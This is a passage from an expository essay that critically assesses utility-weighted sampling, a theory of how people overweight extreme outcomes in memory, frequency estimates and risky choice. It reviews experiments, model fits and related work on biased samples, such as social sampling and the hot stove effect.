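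The fallacy occurs only if the difference in stakes outweighs the difference in probability. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a smoke alarm is broken, which matters 1 unit, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that it is broken and there is a fire. If the fire matters 50 units, the broken alarm scores 0.1 and the combination scores 0.05, so there is no fallacy. The fire must matter more than 100 units, because the combination is 100 times less likely.

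A deeper problem is that the argument works only if people treat a broken alarm and a fire with a broken alarm as separate items. If the mind samples complete outcomes, as the theory claims, anyone who imagines a fire with a broken alarm also imagines a broken alarm, so thoughts of a broken alarm can't be rarer than thoughts of the combination. People may well treat the two as separate, but that is an extra assumption, and it doesn't help explain the Linda problem, since a feminist bank teller is not obviously a more extreme outcome than a bank teller.

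### Choosing in a second and a half

The group ran its own test of time pressure in *Sample-based Variant of Expected Utility Explains Effects of Time Pressure* (da Silva Castanheira, Nobandegani and Otto, 2019). They recruited 100 people online and analysed the 72 who met the deadlines and passed checks on attention and accuracy. Each person chose between a sure amount and a gamble 120 times, 60 times after 1.5 seconds of thought and 60 times after 5 seconds. The gambles had chances of either at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent, the amounts ranged from $1 to $200, and the outcomes affected people's pay.

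With 5 seconds to decide, people gambled more on losses than on gains, and the probabilities shifted their choices toward the fourfold pattern, though this shift was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). With 1.5 seconds, the difference between gains and losses dominated and probability mattered less. People who did better on a timed symbol-matching task also showed more of the fourfold pattern, as expected if people who think faster draw more samples. The rushed choices weren't random, since people still correctly answered 91 percent of the questions that had an obvious answer, although the researchers had already excluded those who did badly on them.

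These results match the first two columns of the table, and the researchers modelled the two conditions as one sample and two. But they also assume that the number of samples is proportional to the time available. If 1.5 seconds allows one sample, 5 seconds should allow three, and with three samples at these stakes the fourfold pattern mostly disappears again from the formula's predictions. The experiment supports the claim that people take probability into account more when they have longer to think, but it gives less support to this formula as the reason.

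Other studies of time pressure have found conflicting effects. *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes* (2024) reports that randomly assigned time limits made people more cautious about gains and more willing to gamble on losses. *Tempus Fugit* reports two experiments in which pressure had no effect on choices about gains and made people more cautious about losses. Wegier and Spaniol (2015) also found that pressure reduced gambling on losses when people read a description of the odds, but found no effect when people had learned the odds by experience. According to the review *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, most studies find that pressure makes people take more risks for gains.

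*How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 results from 83 papers, covering more than 65,000 people. Time pressure increased risk taking in 38.5 percent of the results and reduced it in 61.5 percent. It was more likely to reduce risk taking when the outcomes were losses, which fits poorly with a model that predicts more risk taking over losses under pressure.

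The model makes a narrower prediction, however, which is that going from two samples to one should make people more willing to gamble on unlikely losses and less willing to gamble on likely ones, with the reverse for gains. A study that pools likely and unlikely outcomes could therefore find an effect in either direction, or none, without contradicting the model. The prediction about how one sample compares with very many is also still open, because the longest thinking time in the group's experiment was 5 seconds, which they counted as two samples.

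## Does the theory match what people remember, estimate and choose?

If utility-weighted sampling describes how people think, they should recall extreme outcomes more easily than ordinary ones, overestimate how often extreme outcomes happen, and give them too much weight when choosing. Psychologists have tested all three predictions, mostly without time pressure.

### Murders, headaches and moving house

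Lieder and colleagues tested the prediction about frequency with 100 people recruited online. Each person estimated how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015, from headaches to murder, and could earn up to $2 for accuracy. They also rated how extreme each event was on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the events, including being elected president, were attention checks. Removing these events and the 22 people who failed a check left 37 events and 78 people.

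People tended to overestimate more extreme events by larger factors, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across the 37 events. They rated murder the most extreme, at 93, and their average estimate was about 160 times the true number, compared with about ten times for suicide. Estimates for headaches, the least extreme event, were 4 percent too low, and those for moving house were 52 percent too low. Across individual judgments, the correlation was much weaker, at 0.14. Some events also didn't fit the pattern. For example, people rated a major injury or serious illness at 85 for extremity, but their estimates were about a fifth too low.

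But the extreme events also tended to be rare. Extremity and true frequency had a rank correlation of −0.67, and the regression effect makes people overestimate rare events whether or not they are extreme. How much more extremity explains depends on how closely overestimation followed rarity. If that correlation was 0.69, extremity explains nothing more, because rarity alone would produce the 0.46 correlation between extremity and overestimation (0.67 × 0.69). Regression could easily produce a correlation of 0.69 between rarity and overestimation.

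The rates used as the truth are also less reliable than they look. Lieder and colleagues asked people about 2015, but took the rates of stressful life events from norms published in 2001 and the rate of headaches from a study published in 1991. The age of these sources hardly matters for a 160-fold error, but it could account for some of the small errors on ordinary events.

Lieder and colleagues recognised that rarity was a problem, and turned to experiments in which extreme outcomes happened exactly as often as ordinary ones.

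### What people remember about the doors

*The influence of reward value on memory and decision making* (Madan, 2014) reports those experiments, which were joint work with the psychologists Elliot Ludvig and Marcia Spetch. Students played a computer game with four doors. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave either 40 points or nothing, with even odds. The other two doors worked the same way but took points away. Nobody told the students the odds, so they had to learn them by clicking on doors and seeing what they won or lost.

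On half of the 240 turns, participants chose between the two gain doors or between the two loss doors. The risky door had the same average value as the sure one, so a preference for either shows how people weighed the risky door's two outcomes. Those outcomes were equally common, so regression toward the middle can't make one seem more frequent than the other.

Afterwards, the students saw each door again and typed the first outcome that came to mind. In a second experiment, with other students, every payoff was 40 points higher, so 0 became the worst outcome and 80 the best. The table shows how many students named the extreme outcome first, out of those who named either of the risky door's two outcomes. (The counts follow from the test statistics in the thesis.)

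| Risky door | Extreme outcome | Students who named it first | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or +40 | +40 | 60 of 90 (67%) | 83% |
| 0 or −40 | −40 | 73 of 88 (83%) | 88% |
| 40 or 80 | 80 | 37 of 61 (61%) | 88% |
| 0 or 40, in the game with no losses | 0 | 58 of 62 (94%) | 90% |

The extreme outcome came first in all four cases, as the theory predicts. But the model treats the best and worst outcomes almost alike, while the students recalled the worst outcomes much more readily than the best.

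Two sets of predictions appear to be swapped in Lieder and colleagues' table. It lists the figures above as estimates of frequency, and gives lower ones, such as 64.5 percent for +40, for what comes to mind first. In the model, the weights pull frequency estimates back toward the truth, so recall should be the more biased of the two. The average turn in the first game earned about 7 points, because students nearly always took the gain when they could choose between a gain and a loss. The +40 is therefore 33 points from the average and the 0 is 7 points from it, so +40 should come to mind 33 times in 40, or 83 percent of the time. With the four samples that Lieder and colleagues assumed, weighting then brings the estimated frequency down to about 65 percent, which matches the figure the table gives for recall.

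### Estimates and choices at the doors

The students also estimated how often each door had led to each outcome. For three of the four risky doors, they judged the extreme outcome more common than the other. The exception was the door that paid 40 or 80, where the two estimates were almost equal. Yet Lieder and colleagues write that their learning model "correctly predicted" an overestimate for that door, of 56 percent for the 80 against 43 percent for the 40. In the first game, the students overestimated how often they had won 40, but the fitted model showed no such bias.

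Nearly half of the students in the first game correctly said that the two outcomes were equally common. Yet 53 percent of those who were right about the gain door named +40 first, and 23 percent named 0. They were still more willing to gamble on gains than on losses. Evidently an outcome can come to mind first, and perhaps affect a choice, without the person misjudging how often it happens. This fits a theory in which people choose directly from what comes to mind.

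In the last part of the first game, students chose the risky gain door 45 percent of the time and the risky loss door 35 percent of the time. The model, which Lieder and colleagues had fitted to these choices, gave 54 and 36 percent. In the second game, students took the risk 55 percent of the time with the better pair of doors and 14 percent with the worse pair, compared with 60 and 31 percent in the model.

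The model therefore predicts the order correctly. But someone who overweights a win of 40 should take the risky gain more than half the time, and students in the first game took it slightly less than half the time. Madan suggests that people may also weigh bad outcomes more heavily than good ones, which would offset some of the appeal of a big win.

Individual students' choices also correlated with what they remembered. Students who recalled +40 first gambled more on gains than those who recalled 0 (a correlation of 0.31), and students who recalled −40 first gambled less on losses (−0.44). These correlations control for the outcomes each student received, so they don't just reflect luck. The learning model reproduced a similar link between choices and frequency estimates, with correlations of 0.23 for gains and −0.44 for losses, compared with 0.16 and −0.48 for the students.

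These correlations are among the best evidence for the theory, but they don't show that memory caused the choices. The memory tests came after the game, and Madan points out that extreme outcomes may have been more striking when they occurred, which could have affected memory and choice separately. Lieder and colleagues concede this too, though they think it plausible that memory is the cause.

### Gambles on paper

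The theory has also predicted choices between described gambles, where people read the payoffs and probabilities, reasonably well. In a competition run from the Technion, a university in Israel, researchers fitted their models to people's choices on one set of problems and then predicted choices on a new set. Lieder and colleagues later applied their model to the same data. They tested their learning model in the same way on data from a separate contest in the competition, where people learned about gambles by trying them repeatedly.

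The table gives the typical gap between predicted and actual choices over the 60 new problems in each contest. For example, an error of 16 means that if 70 percent of people took a gamble, a typical prediction would be 54 or 86 percent. (The figures are square roots of the mean squared errors. The best model in each contest could be a baseline provided for comparison, not only one that researchers had entered.)

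| Model | Described gambles | Experienced gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Utility-weighted sampling | 16 points | 11 points |
| Best model in the competition | 11 points | 8 points |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 29 points | not tested |
| Basic reinforcement learning | not tested | 16 points |

Lieder and colleagues stress that their model, utility-weighted sampling, beat cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of Kahneman and Tversky's account. The comparison favors their model, because plain prospect theory predicts that everyone will make the same choice and is penalized heavily whenever people disagree. Plain prospect theory predicted the more popular option in 93 percent of the problems, compared with 87 percent for utility-weighted sampling. A version of prospect theory with random variation added was the best of the models for described gambles.

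Utility-weighted sampling also predicted gambling rates that were too close to 50 percent. On problems where people mostly gambled, they did so 79 percent of the time, but the model predicted 66 percent. On problems where they mostly played safe, they gambled 22 percent of the time, but the model predicted 36 percent.

The theory is broader than most of the best competing models, which were specific to one contest. Lieder and colleagues used the same idea for memory, estimates and both kinds of choice. They then tried to reproduce three well-known puzzles using the settings from the contest on described gambles.

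The first is the Allais paradox. Suppose someone can choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most people take the certain money. Removing a 66 percent chance of $2,400 from both options leaves a choice between a 34 percent chance of $2,400 and a 33 percent chance of $2,500, and most people now prefer the larger prize. According to expected utility theory, the preference should not change, because both options lost the same thing.

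In the model, the share choosing the lottery with the $2,500 prize rises from 44 percent in the first choice to 50.4 percent in the second. This shift is in the right direction but much smaller than the one Kahneman and Tversky observed. Lieder and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the ten samples used in the fit, since bias shrinks as the number of samples increases.

This result also depends on noise in the model. Without the random error in its utilities, a person facing the first choice would think of the lottery paying $100 more 58 percent of the time and of it paying nothing 42 percent of the time. Someone who counted these thoughts would usually choose the lottery, unlike most people. But $100 is only 4 percent of the range of payoffs, and the error has a standard deviation of 17 percent of that range, so many of the thoughts that should favour the lottery count against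 it.

Noise also accounts for the fourfold pattern in these simulations, since without it thoughts of winning and losing cancel out. The noise mostly affects whichever outcome is closer to the sure amount, so the more extreme outcome has more influence on the choice. Lieder and colleagues explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets in the same way. Their simulated person buys a Powerball ticket 49.7 percent of the times they consider it, which is close to chance.

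The third puzzle is the *preference reversal*, in which people put a higher price on one gamble but choose the other. For example, many people price a 40 percent chance of $2 higher than an 80 percent chance of $1, but then choose the second.

The theory can explain this. When someone prices a gamble on its own, winning nothing has no utility and hardly ever comes to mind, so the price depends mostly on the size of the prize. When she chooses between two gambles, her choice depends on the differences between their payoffs. Here the safer gamble pays $1 with a probability of 0.8, and the riskier one pays $2 with a probability of 0.4. The safer gamble pays $1 more when it wins alone, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The riskier one pays $2 more when it wins alone, with a probability of 0.08, and $1 more when both win, with a probability of 0.32. Multiplying each probability by the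 difference in payoff gives the thoughts favouring each gamble a total weight of 0.48, so the theory predicts that she is equally likely to choose either.

In the simulations, 42 percent of people reversed their preference, close to the nearly 50 percent in experiments. But in a third of the simulated reversals, people priced the safer gamble higher and then chose the riskier one, which real people rarely do.

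The model also fails to explain the *common-ratio effect*. Someone who prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000 may also prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000, even though the second choice only divides both probabilities by four. When Lieder and colleagues simulated an experiment on this effect, the model always chose the gamble with the higher average value. They conclude that people also distort stated probabilities in a way that doesn't depend on the outcomes, which utility-weighted sampling doesn't account for.

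### Described and experienced risks

People often choose differently depending on whether they read about a risk or learned about it from experience, which psychologists call the *description–experience gap*. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues reported this gap for rare events in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. People tend to overweight rare events when they read the odds and underweight them when they learn the odds from experience.

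The gap also appears when no outcome is rare. People who read about gambles are usually more cautious about gains than about losses, but when choosing between doors, they gambled more on gains than on losses. In *The role of memory in distinguishing risky decisions from experience and description*, Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2016) link this reversal especially to choices that include a possible big win or big loss.

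Lieder and colleagues tested their two models, one for described gambles and one for experienced gambles, on the 60 problems from the competition. The difference between the models' predictions had the same sign as the difference between people's choices in 95 percent of the problems, and the two differences correlated at 0.89. This is impressive because they had not fitted the models to the difference between people's described and experienced choices.

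They give two reasons for it. One is that people who learn by experience may never see a rare outcome, or may forget it. The other is that people who read about two gambles compare their outcomes directly, while people who learn by experience recall each option's outcomes separately.

The fitted settings don't support the part about forgetting, because the rate of forgetting in that fit was zero. In the fitted model, people started out expecting a payoff three times as large as the range of payoffs on offer, and their expectations moved only 5 percent of the way toward each new result. In a gamble that pays a prize or nothing, the prize would be closer to what they expected than nothing would be for about the first 35 choices, so it would leave the weaker trace in memory. That could help the model neglect rare wins as people do, but through the opposite of the mechanism the theory was meant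 to describe.

A harder test varies whether the rare outcomes are also the extreme ones. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment of this kind with 250 people, 241 of whom passed the attention checks. They played the door game, with gambles that had a 10 percent chance of one outcome and a 90 percent chance of the other. In one group, the rare outcomes were the extremes, +40 and −40. In the other, the rare outcome was always 0.

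The table compares people's choices with two calculations. In the first, a person recalls three outcomes in proportion to how often they happened. In the second, the person recalls one outcome by utility-weighted sampling, with utility measured relative to the average result in the game. Neither calculation includes noise or forgetting.

| Gamble and sure alternative | People who gambled | Three representative memories | One utility-weighted memory |
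|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of +40, or a sure +4 | 24% | 27% | 84% |
| 10% chance of −40, or a sure −4 | 79% | 73% | 15% |
| 90% chance of +40, or a sure +36 | 91% | 73% | 98% |
| 90% chance of −40, or a sure −36 | 7% | 27% | 2% |

When the extreme outcome was common, utility-weighted sampling comes closer to what people did. When it was rare, the theory predicts the reverse of what they did. Drawing more memories doesn't fix this, because for any number up to ten the first figure never falls below about 36 percent. This is a problem for the theory because it was designed to explain rare disasters and jackpots, although participants were risking points, not their lives.

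Still, people neglected the rare outcome 12 to 18 percentage points less when it was extreme. A model in which people recall three past outcomes, mostly at random, reproduced this pattern when extreme outcomes were 5 percent more likely to be included. That boost is much smaller than it would be if people recalled outcomes in proportion to their size.

The direction of the rarity effect may differ between tasks. Elston, Leuthold and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Outcomes Accentuate Overweighting of Low Probabilities and Underweighting of High Probabilities*, report that people overweight low probabilities in choices from experience, and more so when outcomes are extreme.

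### Six fits and six sets of settings

The model can match so many results partly because Lieder and colleagues estimated its settings separately for each data set. The noise in the table is a proportion of the payoff range, so 0.5 would be half the distance between the best and worst outcomes.

| Data | Model | Samples | Noise | Choices made at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, with memory tests | Basic | 4 | 0.05 | None assumed |
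| Doors, with memory tests | Learning | 2 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Doors, four choice experiments | Basic | 2 | 0.65 | None assumed |
| Doors, four choice experiments | Learning | 1 | 0.1 | 64% |
| Competition, described gambles | Basic | 10 | 0.17 | 7% |
| Competition, experienced gambles | Learning | 9 | 0.1 | 12% |

Some variation in the noise is reasonable, since people may think harder about some tasks than others. But for students clicking on nearly identical doors, the noise is 0.05 in one row and 0.65 in another. A standard deviation of 0.65 is larger than the difference between winning 40 points and winning nothing, which is 0.5 on this scale. When the learning model is fitted to the same four experiments, the noise is modest, but the model has people choosing at random almost two-thirds of the time. In the model, a memory also loses 37.5 percent of its strength each time a person chooses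 the same door again, so less than a tenth remains after five more choices. People would then recall mostly the last few results, which are a poor record of how often each outcome occurs.

The fit to the memory experiment is even stranger. It implies that students began the game expecting to win 560 points a turn, when the most anyone could win was 40. Memories don't fade in this fit, so a win on the first turn would leave a trace about 13 times as strong as the same win later, when the student expected a result near zero. Madan checked for such an effect and found that neither the first nor the last outcome students experienced was related to their answers on the memory tests.

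None of this shows that the central idea is wrong. The learning model has seven parameters and only a few dozen choice frequencies to constrain them, and Lieder and colleagues say that its details may change. But the number of samples also determines whether the biases are a sensible response to limited time. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that imagining an outcome may take so little effort that people ought to draw many more samples than they seem to. The biases would then be larger than a resource-rational mind should have. They conclude only that the biases could be rational in principle, and call for independent measurements of how long a sample takes.

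### What makes an outcome extreme?

The theory measures how extreme an outcome is by its distance from the average. Madan and colleagues instead proposed an *extreme-outcome rule*, in which people give extra weight to the best and worst outcomes in a situation, whatever their distance from the average. The four choice experiments in the thesis are more informative about which account is right than the memory tests, because they kept the choice the same and changed the range of outcomes around it.

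In the third experiment, 37 students played with the original four doors and four others with payoffs twice as large. Students gambled more on gains than on losses when the payoffs were 80, but not when they were 40, although students had done so when 40 was the largest payoff in the game. In the fourth, students saw either only gains or only losses. They gambled most when the risky door offered the best outcome in the game and least when it offered the worst. A possible outcome of 0 therefore made them gamble more in the game with only losses and less in the game with only gains.

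The fourth experiment fits either account, since 0 is both far from the average and at the edge of the range. The third is harder for the theory to explain, because adding larger gains and losses in equal measure hardly changes the average, so 40 is about as far from it as before. Lieder and colleagues account for the result by dividing every payoff by the range. This doesn't change which outcomes come to mind, but it makes the noise larger relative to a payoff of 40, which can weaken the preference but not remove it.

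Later experiments tried to separate the explanations. Ludvig, Madan and colleagues (2018), in *Living near the edge*, found that people gave extra weight to outcomes near the ends of the range as well as to the best and worst ones. Distinctiveness, meaning being rarer or further from other outcomes, did not explain the effect. This is evidence against the idea that people remember extremes merely because they stand out. It helps less in telling whether distance from the average or position at the edge matters, since outcomes near the ends of the range are usually far from the average too.

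In *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*, Holwerda and Newell designed two experiments to test whether an outcome counts as extreme because it is the single best or worst, or because it is far from the centre. They found some evidence that distance from the centre matters, so the idea that the single best and worst outcomes have a special status may be too simple.

The most recent evidence suggests that the range of outcomes plays a role. In the last experiment of *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues, 2026), 390 people played the door game with an extra "wildcard" door. During the first three blocks, the wildcard gave some people 5 or 95 points, which were the worst and best outcomes in the game, and gave others 45 or 55. The average was 50 points for both groups.

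The more extreme wildcard changed how people chose between the other doors when it appeared at the start, but not when it appeared only in the later blocks. A measure based only on distance from the average predicts no change, because the two wildcards have the same average. People seem to decide early which outcomes are the extremes and keep to that judgment.

That also fits poorly with the learning model, in which the expected reward keeps adjusting to new results. By contrast, the probabilities people encountered early on had no lasting influence in two other experiments by the same team, with 382 people in all. In the first, people chose the risky door 18 to 25 percentage points more often for high payoffs than for low ones, whichever odds they had started with, so the basic effect has held up well in much larger samples than the original ones.

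The overweighting of extreme outcomes also lasts. In *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices*, 277 people learned about safe and risky options, such as 25 points for certain or an even chance of 5 or 45, and still overweighted the extremes when they made choices that counted up to seven days later.

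## What happens when experience itself is a skewed sample?

The players in the door games saw good and bad outcomes at close to their true rates, so any bias in their choices came from memory or judgment. Outside the laboratory, a person's experience can be skewed before memory affects it. Payoffs in the world are skewed when the largest gains and losses are also the rarest. Exposure is skewed when a person's place in the world keeps her from meeting a fair sample of cases. A mind that gives extra weight to extreme outcomes can cope with skewed payoffs much better than with skewed exposure.

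### Large rewards are usually unlikely

Pleskac and Hertwig (2014), in *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, found that larger rewards were less likely in all six settings they examined: roulette, 34,443 bets on British horse races, group life insurance, farmers' choices of bull semen, academics' choices of journal, and a bargaining game. For example, psychology journals whose papers attract more citations tend to accept a smaller share of submissions, though the correlation is weak (−0.26).

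Markets explain the link for bets. A bettor wants a good chance of a large prize for a small stake, the bookmaker wants the opposite, and competition pushes them toward a fair bet, in which expected gains equal expected losses. If a bettor stakes l and gains g with probability p, the bet is fair when

p = l / (l + g)

A $2 ticket with a $10 prize gives a net gain of $8 when it wins, so it is fair if it wins 20 percent of the time, which is the price divided by the prize. The true probabilities differed from this formula by an average of half a percentage point in roulette, about two points in life insurance and four in horse racing.

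The farmers' case is different because breeding companies have no reason to sell semen from bulls that are poor in both fertility and the profit their daughters bring. The correlation between the two qualities was −0.39 among the 136 bulls with full records in one catalogue, but only −0.13 among the 1,905 bulls that companies could have chosen from. Because the companies have already removed the worst animals, farmers see a sharper trade-off than really exists, and much of what looks like a skewed payoff comes from skewed exposure.

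People seem to expect large prizes to be unlikely. Pleskac and Hertwig offered 138 students the chance to pay $2 and draw a marble from a basket of 100, without saying how many marbles would win. The prize was $2.50, $4, $10 or $20, depending on the group. Students who could win more expected fewer winning marbles. This expectation works against availability bias, because even when a large jackpot comes to mind easily, its size is a reason to think it unlikely.

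Compared with the fair-bet formula, the students' estimates were too low for the small prizes and too high for the large ones. Either overestimation of extreme outcomes or the regression effect would produce this pattern, because the largest prize was also the least likely. The ratings of murders and headaches are ambiguous for the same reason.

The formula also shows what utility-weighted sampling does in a market. In a fair bet, the gain times the probability of winning equals the loss times the probability of losing. If utility is proportional to money, winning and losing therefore come to mind equally often, however large the prize is relative to the stake. For a bet on a single number in American roulette, winning happens once in 38 spins but comes to mind 49 percent of the time. The bettor has no strong inclination either way, which is reasonable for a bet that loses about five cents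 on the dollar on average.

The link between reward and probability isn't universal. Pleskac and Hertwig point out that laws and social norms can make valuable outcomes common, such as other drivers stopping at red lights. It would be wrong to infer that crossing on a green light is rarely safe because crossing safely is so valuable.

### What a few fair draws leave out

Skewed payoffs are hard to learn from experience because small samples often miss the rare outcome. An event with a 10 percent chance of happening is absent from five draws 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and a 5 percent event is absent from twenty draws 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). This happens even when the samples are fair. Across many people, the 10 percent event makes up 10 percent of draws on average, but no one with five draws can observe that rate. Those who see the event at all see it in at least one draw of five,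 or twice the true rate. Most never see it, which is one reason people who learn about gambles from experience tend to neglect rare outcomes.

Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell, in *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches*, note that a more careful reasoner can err in the other direction. Suppose she starts out thinking that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Her best estimate after some draws is then

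(times seen + 1) / (draws + 2)

Two people with the same experience can misjudge an event's rate in opposite directions, depending on whether they take the sample at face value. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of occurring on each draw, and neither person sees it in five draws. The one who takes the sample at face value estimates the rate at zero, which is too low. The other adds one imagined occurrence and one imagined non-occurrence to the sample and estimates one in seven, or 14 percent, which is too high.

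Favouring extremes in recall can help a person make better use of the rare events she has experienced, but it can't give her memories of events she hasn't. In the earlier parking meter example, a driver who doesn't pay has a 10 percent chance of a fine 20 times as large as the saving. Suppose he knows only his own past visits, forgets none of them, and remembers each one more strongly the more was at stake. The table shows how often he makes the right choice, which is to pay.

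| How he decides | After 5 visits | After 20 visits |
|---|---|---|
| One memory, recalled at its experienced frequency | 10% | 10% |
| One memory, with extremes favoured | 35% | 60% |
| Adds up every visit | 41% | 88% |

After five visits, favouring extremes gets him most of the way to what a complete record would give him, with only one thought. But even a complete record leaves him wrong 59 percent of the time, because in those cases he has never had a fine, so he has no memory of one to make 20 times stronger. The theory's earlier 69 percent success rate assumed that his memories reflected the true odds.

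The weights in importance sampling don't correct this skew either. They correct for the mind recalling extremes too often, so with enough memories the estimate approaches the rate a person has *experienced*. If the driver happened to get two fines in his first five visits, his estimate would approach 40 percent, not 10.

A driver who has never had a parking fine will think of one only if he reads the sign on the meter or listens to people who have been fined. Secondhand sources are skewed too. Newspapers over-report dramatic deaths, and a friend is more likely to mention a fine than parking without one.

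### Accurate minds and poor samples

In *Beware of samples!* (2000), the psychologist Klaus Fiedler argued that many errors of judgment begin with biased samples. People cannot directly perceive a risk or a student's ability, so they have to infer it from samples, which may come from the outside world or from their own memories. These samples are biased because some cases are closer, more striking or more in line with what a person was looking for. Fiedler also argued that people lack the ability to recognise these biases and allow for them.

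Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) similarly proposed that people accurately describe the cases they know, but then treat that description as true of the world. Their title, *The naïve intuitive statistician*, qualifies the 1960s view of people as good intuitive statisticians.

*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) uses this idea to explain why people's probability judgments are often fairly realistic, yet the same people become extremely overconfident when they have to give a range that probably contains the answer. Suppose a woman wants to guess the rent of a flat she hasn't seen, and thinks of five similar flats. If someone asks how likely the rent is to be under £1,000, she can give the share of the five that are under £1,000, which will be right on average over many such samples. If someone asks for a range, she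 might give the lowest and highest of the five rents. The unseen flat's rent is equally likely to have any rank among the six, so it will fall outside her range a third of the time. She reports her sample accurately both times, but a small sample tends to understate how much rents vary.

According to Juslin's final report on the research project, *Man as a naive intuitive statistician*, people seem to reconstruct the shape of a distribution when asked, using the few examples they can hold in mind, rather than storing it as they go along. This is close to the form of the availability heuristic found in the German study of causes of death, in which people judged from a handful of remembered cases.

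### The people one knows

The people we know are a skewed sample of the population, since friends, relatives and colleagues tend to resemble one another. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2012), in *Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments*, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,646 Dutch people about ten aspects of their own lives, including income, wealth, health and friendships. The participants also estimated how the whole adult population was spread over seven levels of each. Three months later, 1,416 of them made the same estimates for the people they met face to face.

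The average of everyone's social circle looked much like the country, as expected from a representative sample. The average estimate of the country was less accurate for all ten characteristics. For conflicts with a partner, the typical error at each level was 13 percentage points for the country and 3 for people's own circles.

In the model that Galesic and colleagues propose, a person starts from her circle and then smooths it:

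estimate = average + s × (share of her circle − average)

With seven income levels, the average share per level is 14.3 percent. If s is 0.5 and 10 percent of the people she knows are at the lowest level, she estimates that about 12 percent of people in the country are at that level.

The social-sampling model reproduces two patterns that psychologists had attributed to vanity or incompetence. Most people have few health problems, but smoothing makes them overestimate how many others have many, so they think their own health compares better than it does. Most people also have little wealth, and smoothing makes them overestimate how many others are rich, so they think their own wealth compares worse than it does. The desire to feel good about oneself could explain the first pattern but not the second. The model also explains why people in poor health overestimated poor health the most, since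 they tend to know more people in poor health. The regression effect alone predicts the same error for everybody. The social-sampling model fitted better than regression on all ten characteristics for people who were badly off, and on seven of ten for people who were well off.

The evidence that people know their own social circles shows only that their descriptions are accurate on average. If one person described her friends as poorer than they are and another described his as richer, the errors would cancel out.

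### How much of the error is in the sample?

Fiedler and colleagues apply this approach to the availability heuristic. They suggest that newspapers, rather than retrieval from memory, could explain why people overestimate deaths from murder and lightning. They also write that countless experiments on the heuristic have produced little evidence of a bias in retrieval.

This goes too far. They sensibly propose recording the sample a person received and comparing it with her judgment. If the sample is already biased, the environment is responsible; otherwise, the mind is. By this test, the bias in the 1973 study of famous names clearly came from the mind, because every listener heard the whole list and most still misjudged which sex was more common. The students at the doors also saw the extreme outcome about as often as the other one, but still tended to recall it first.

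The newspaper explanation has the reverse problem, because a skewed sample doesn't always lead to a skewed judgment. Pachur found that coverage of deaths was heavily skewed toward dramatic causes but that people's estimates mostly were not. Fiedler and colleagues also report that people judge how likeable someone is largely from the traits they hear about, but give extra weight to rare and negative ones, so they do more than average their samples.

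### One bad meal

Sometimes a person skews her own sample. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time. A diner goes once, returns for a second meal only if the first was good, and then judges the restaurant by the share of her meals that were good.

| First meal | Second meal | Share of diners | Share of good meals | Estimate allowing for few meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | None | 50% | 0% | 33% |
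| Good | Bad | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Good | Good | 25% | 100% | 75% |
| Average | | | 37.5% | 47.9% |

The average estimate in the fourth column is 0.375, although the true figure is 0.5 and every diner has counted correctly. The hundred diners eat 150 meals between them, of which 75 are good, as expected. The average is too low because the 50 diners with a bad first meal base their estimates on that meal alone, while the 50 with a good first meal average it with a second that is as likely to be bad as good.

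Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, because someone who is burnt once may avoid stoves and never find out that most of them are cold. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect doesn't require complete avoidance. For a diner who judges a restaurant by averaging her meals there, the bias is the covariance between the first result and one divided by the total number of meals. This is negative whenever a good first meal leads to more meals, so on average she underestimates the restaurant. If she goes back once after a bad first meal, perhaps because friends insist, and nine times after a good one, her average estimate is still only 0.40. If she went back more often after a bad first meal, she would overestimate the restaurant on average. Online ratings are biased in the same way, since poor early reviews keep away customers who might have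 written better ones.

Choosing whether to repeat an experience can partly offset the bias toward extreme events when the event is good. A jackpot keeps a gambler coming back, so her later losses dilute it. After a terrible experience she tends to stop, so it keeps its full weight in her record and remains strong in her memory.

### Could a rational diner avoid this?

The diner in the fourth column makes the obvious mistake of concluding from one bad meal that the restaurant never serves a good one. The last column gives the estimates of a diner who starts out thinking all rates of good meals are equally likely and updates correctly. She puts the rate at a third after one bad meal, and her average error for this restaurant almost disappears.

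Le Mens and Denrell (2011), in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, prove that systematic errors can still arise in people who process their information perfectly and know how their sample came about, as long as their search is "interested". The diner's search is interested because she has to eat the meals she learns from. An inspector whose only job is to find out about the food could visit every restaurant equally often.

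Suppose the rational diner tries many restaurants, whose true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Her estimates correctly average 50 percent, but half of them are below 50 percent, a sixth are exactly 50 and only a third are above. Denrell finds the same skew in simulations of rational learners who take two samples, then ten more if the first two look good or one more if they don't. Between 53 and 58 percent of these learners end up believing that what they sampled is below average. The average estimate is still correct because the optimists have more evidence and hold stronger views than the pessimists.

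It would not be sensible for her to go back either, because after a bad meal she expects a good one there a third of the time, compared with half the time at a restaurant she hasn't tried. Her experience is skewed because she chooses the restaurants where she is more likely to eat well.

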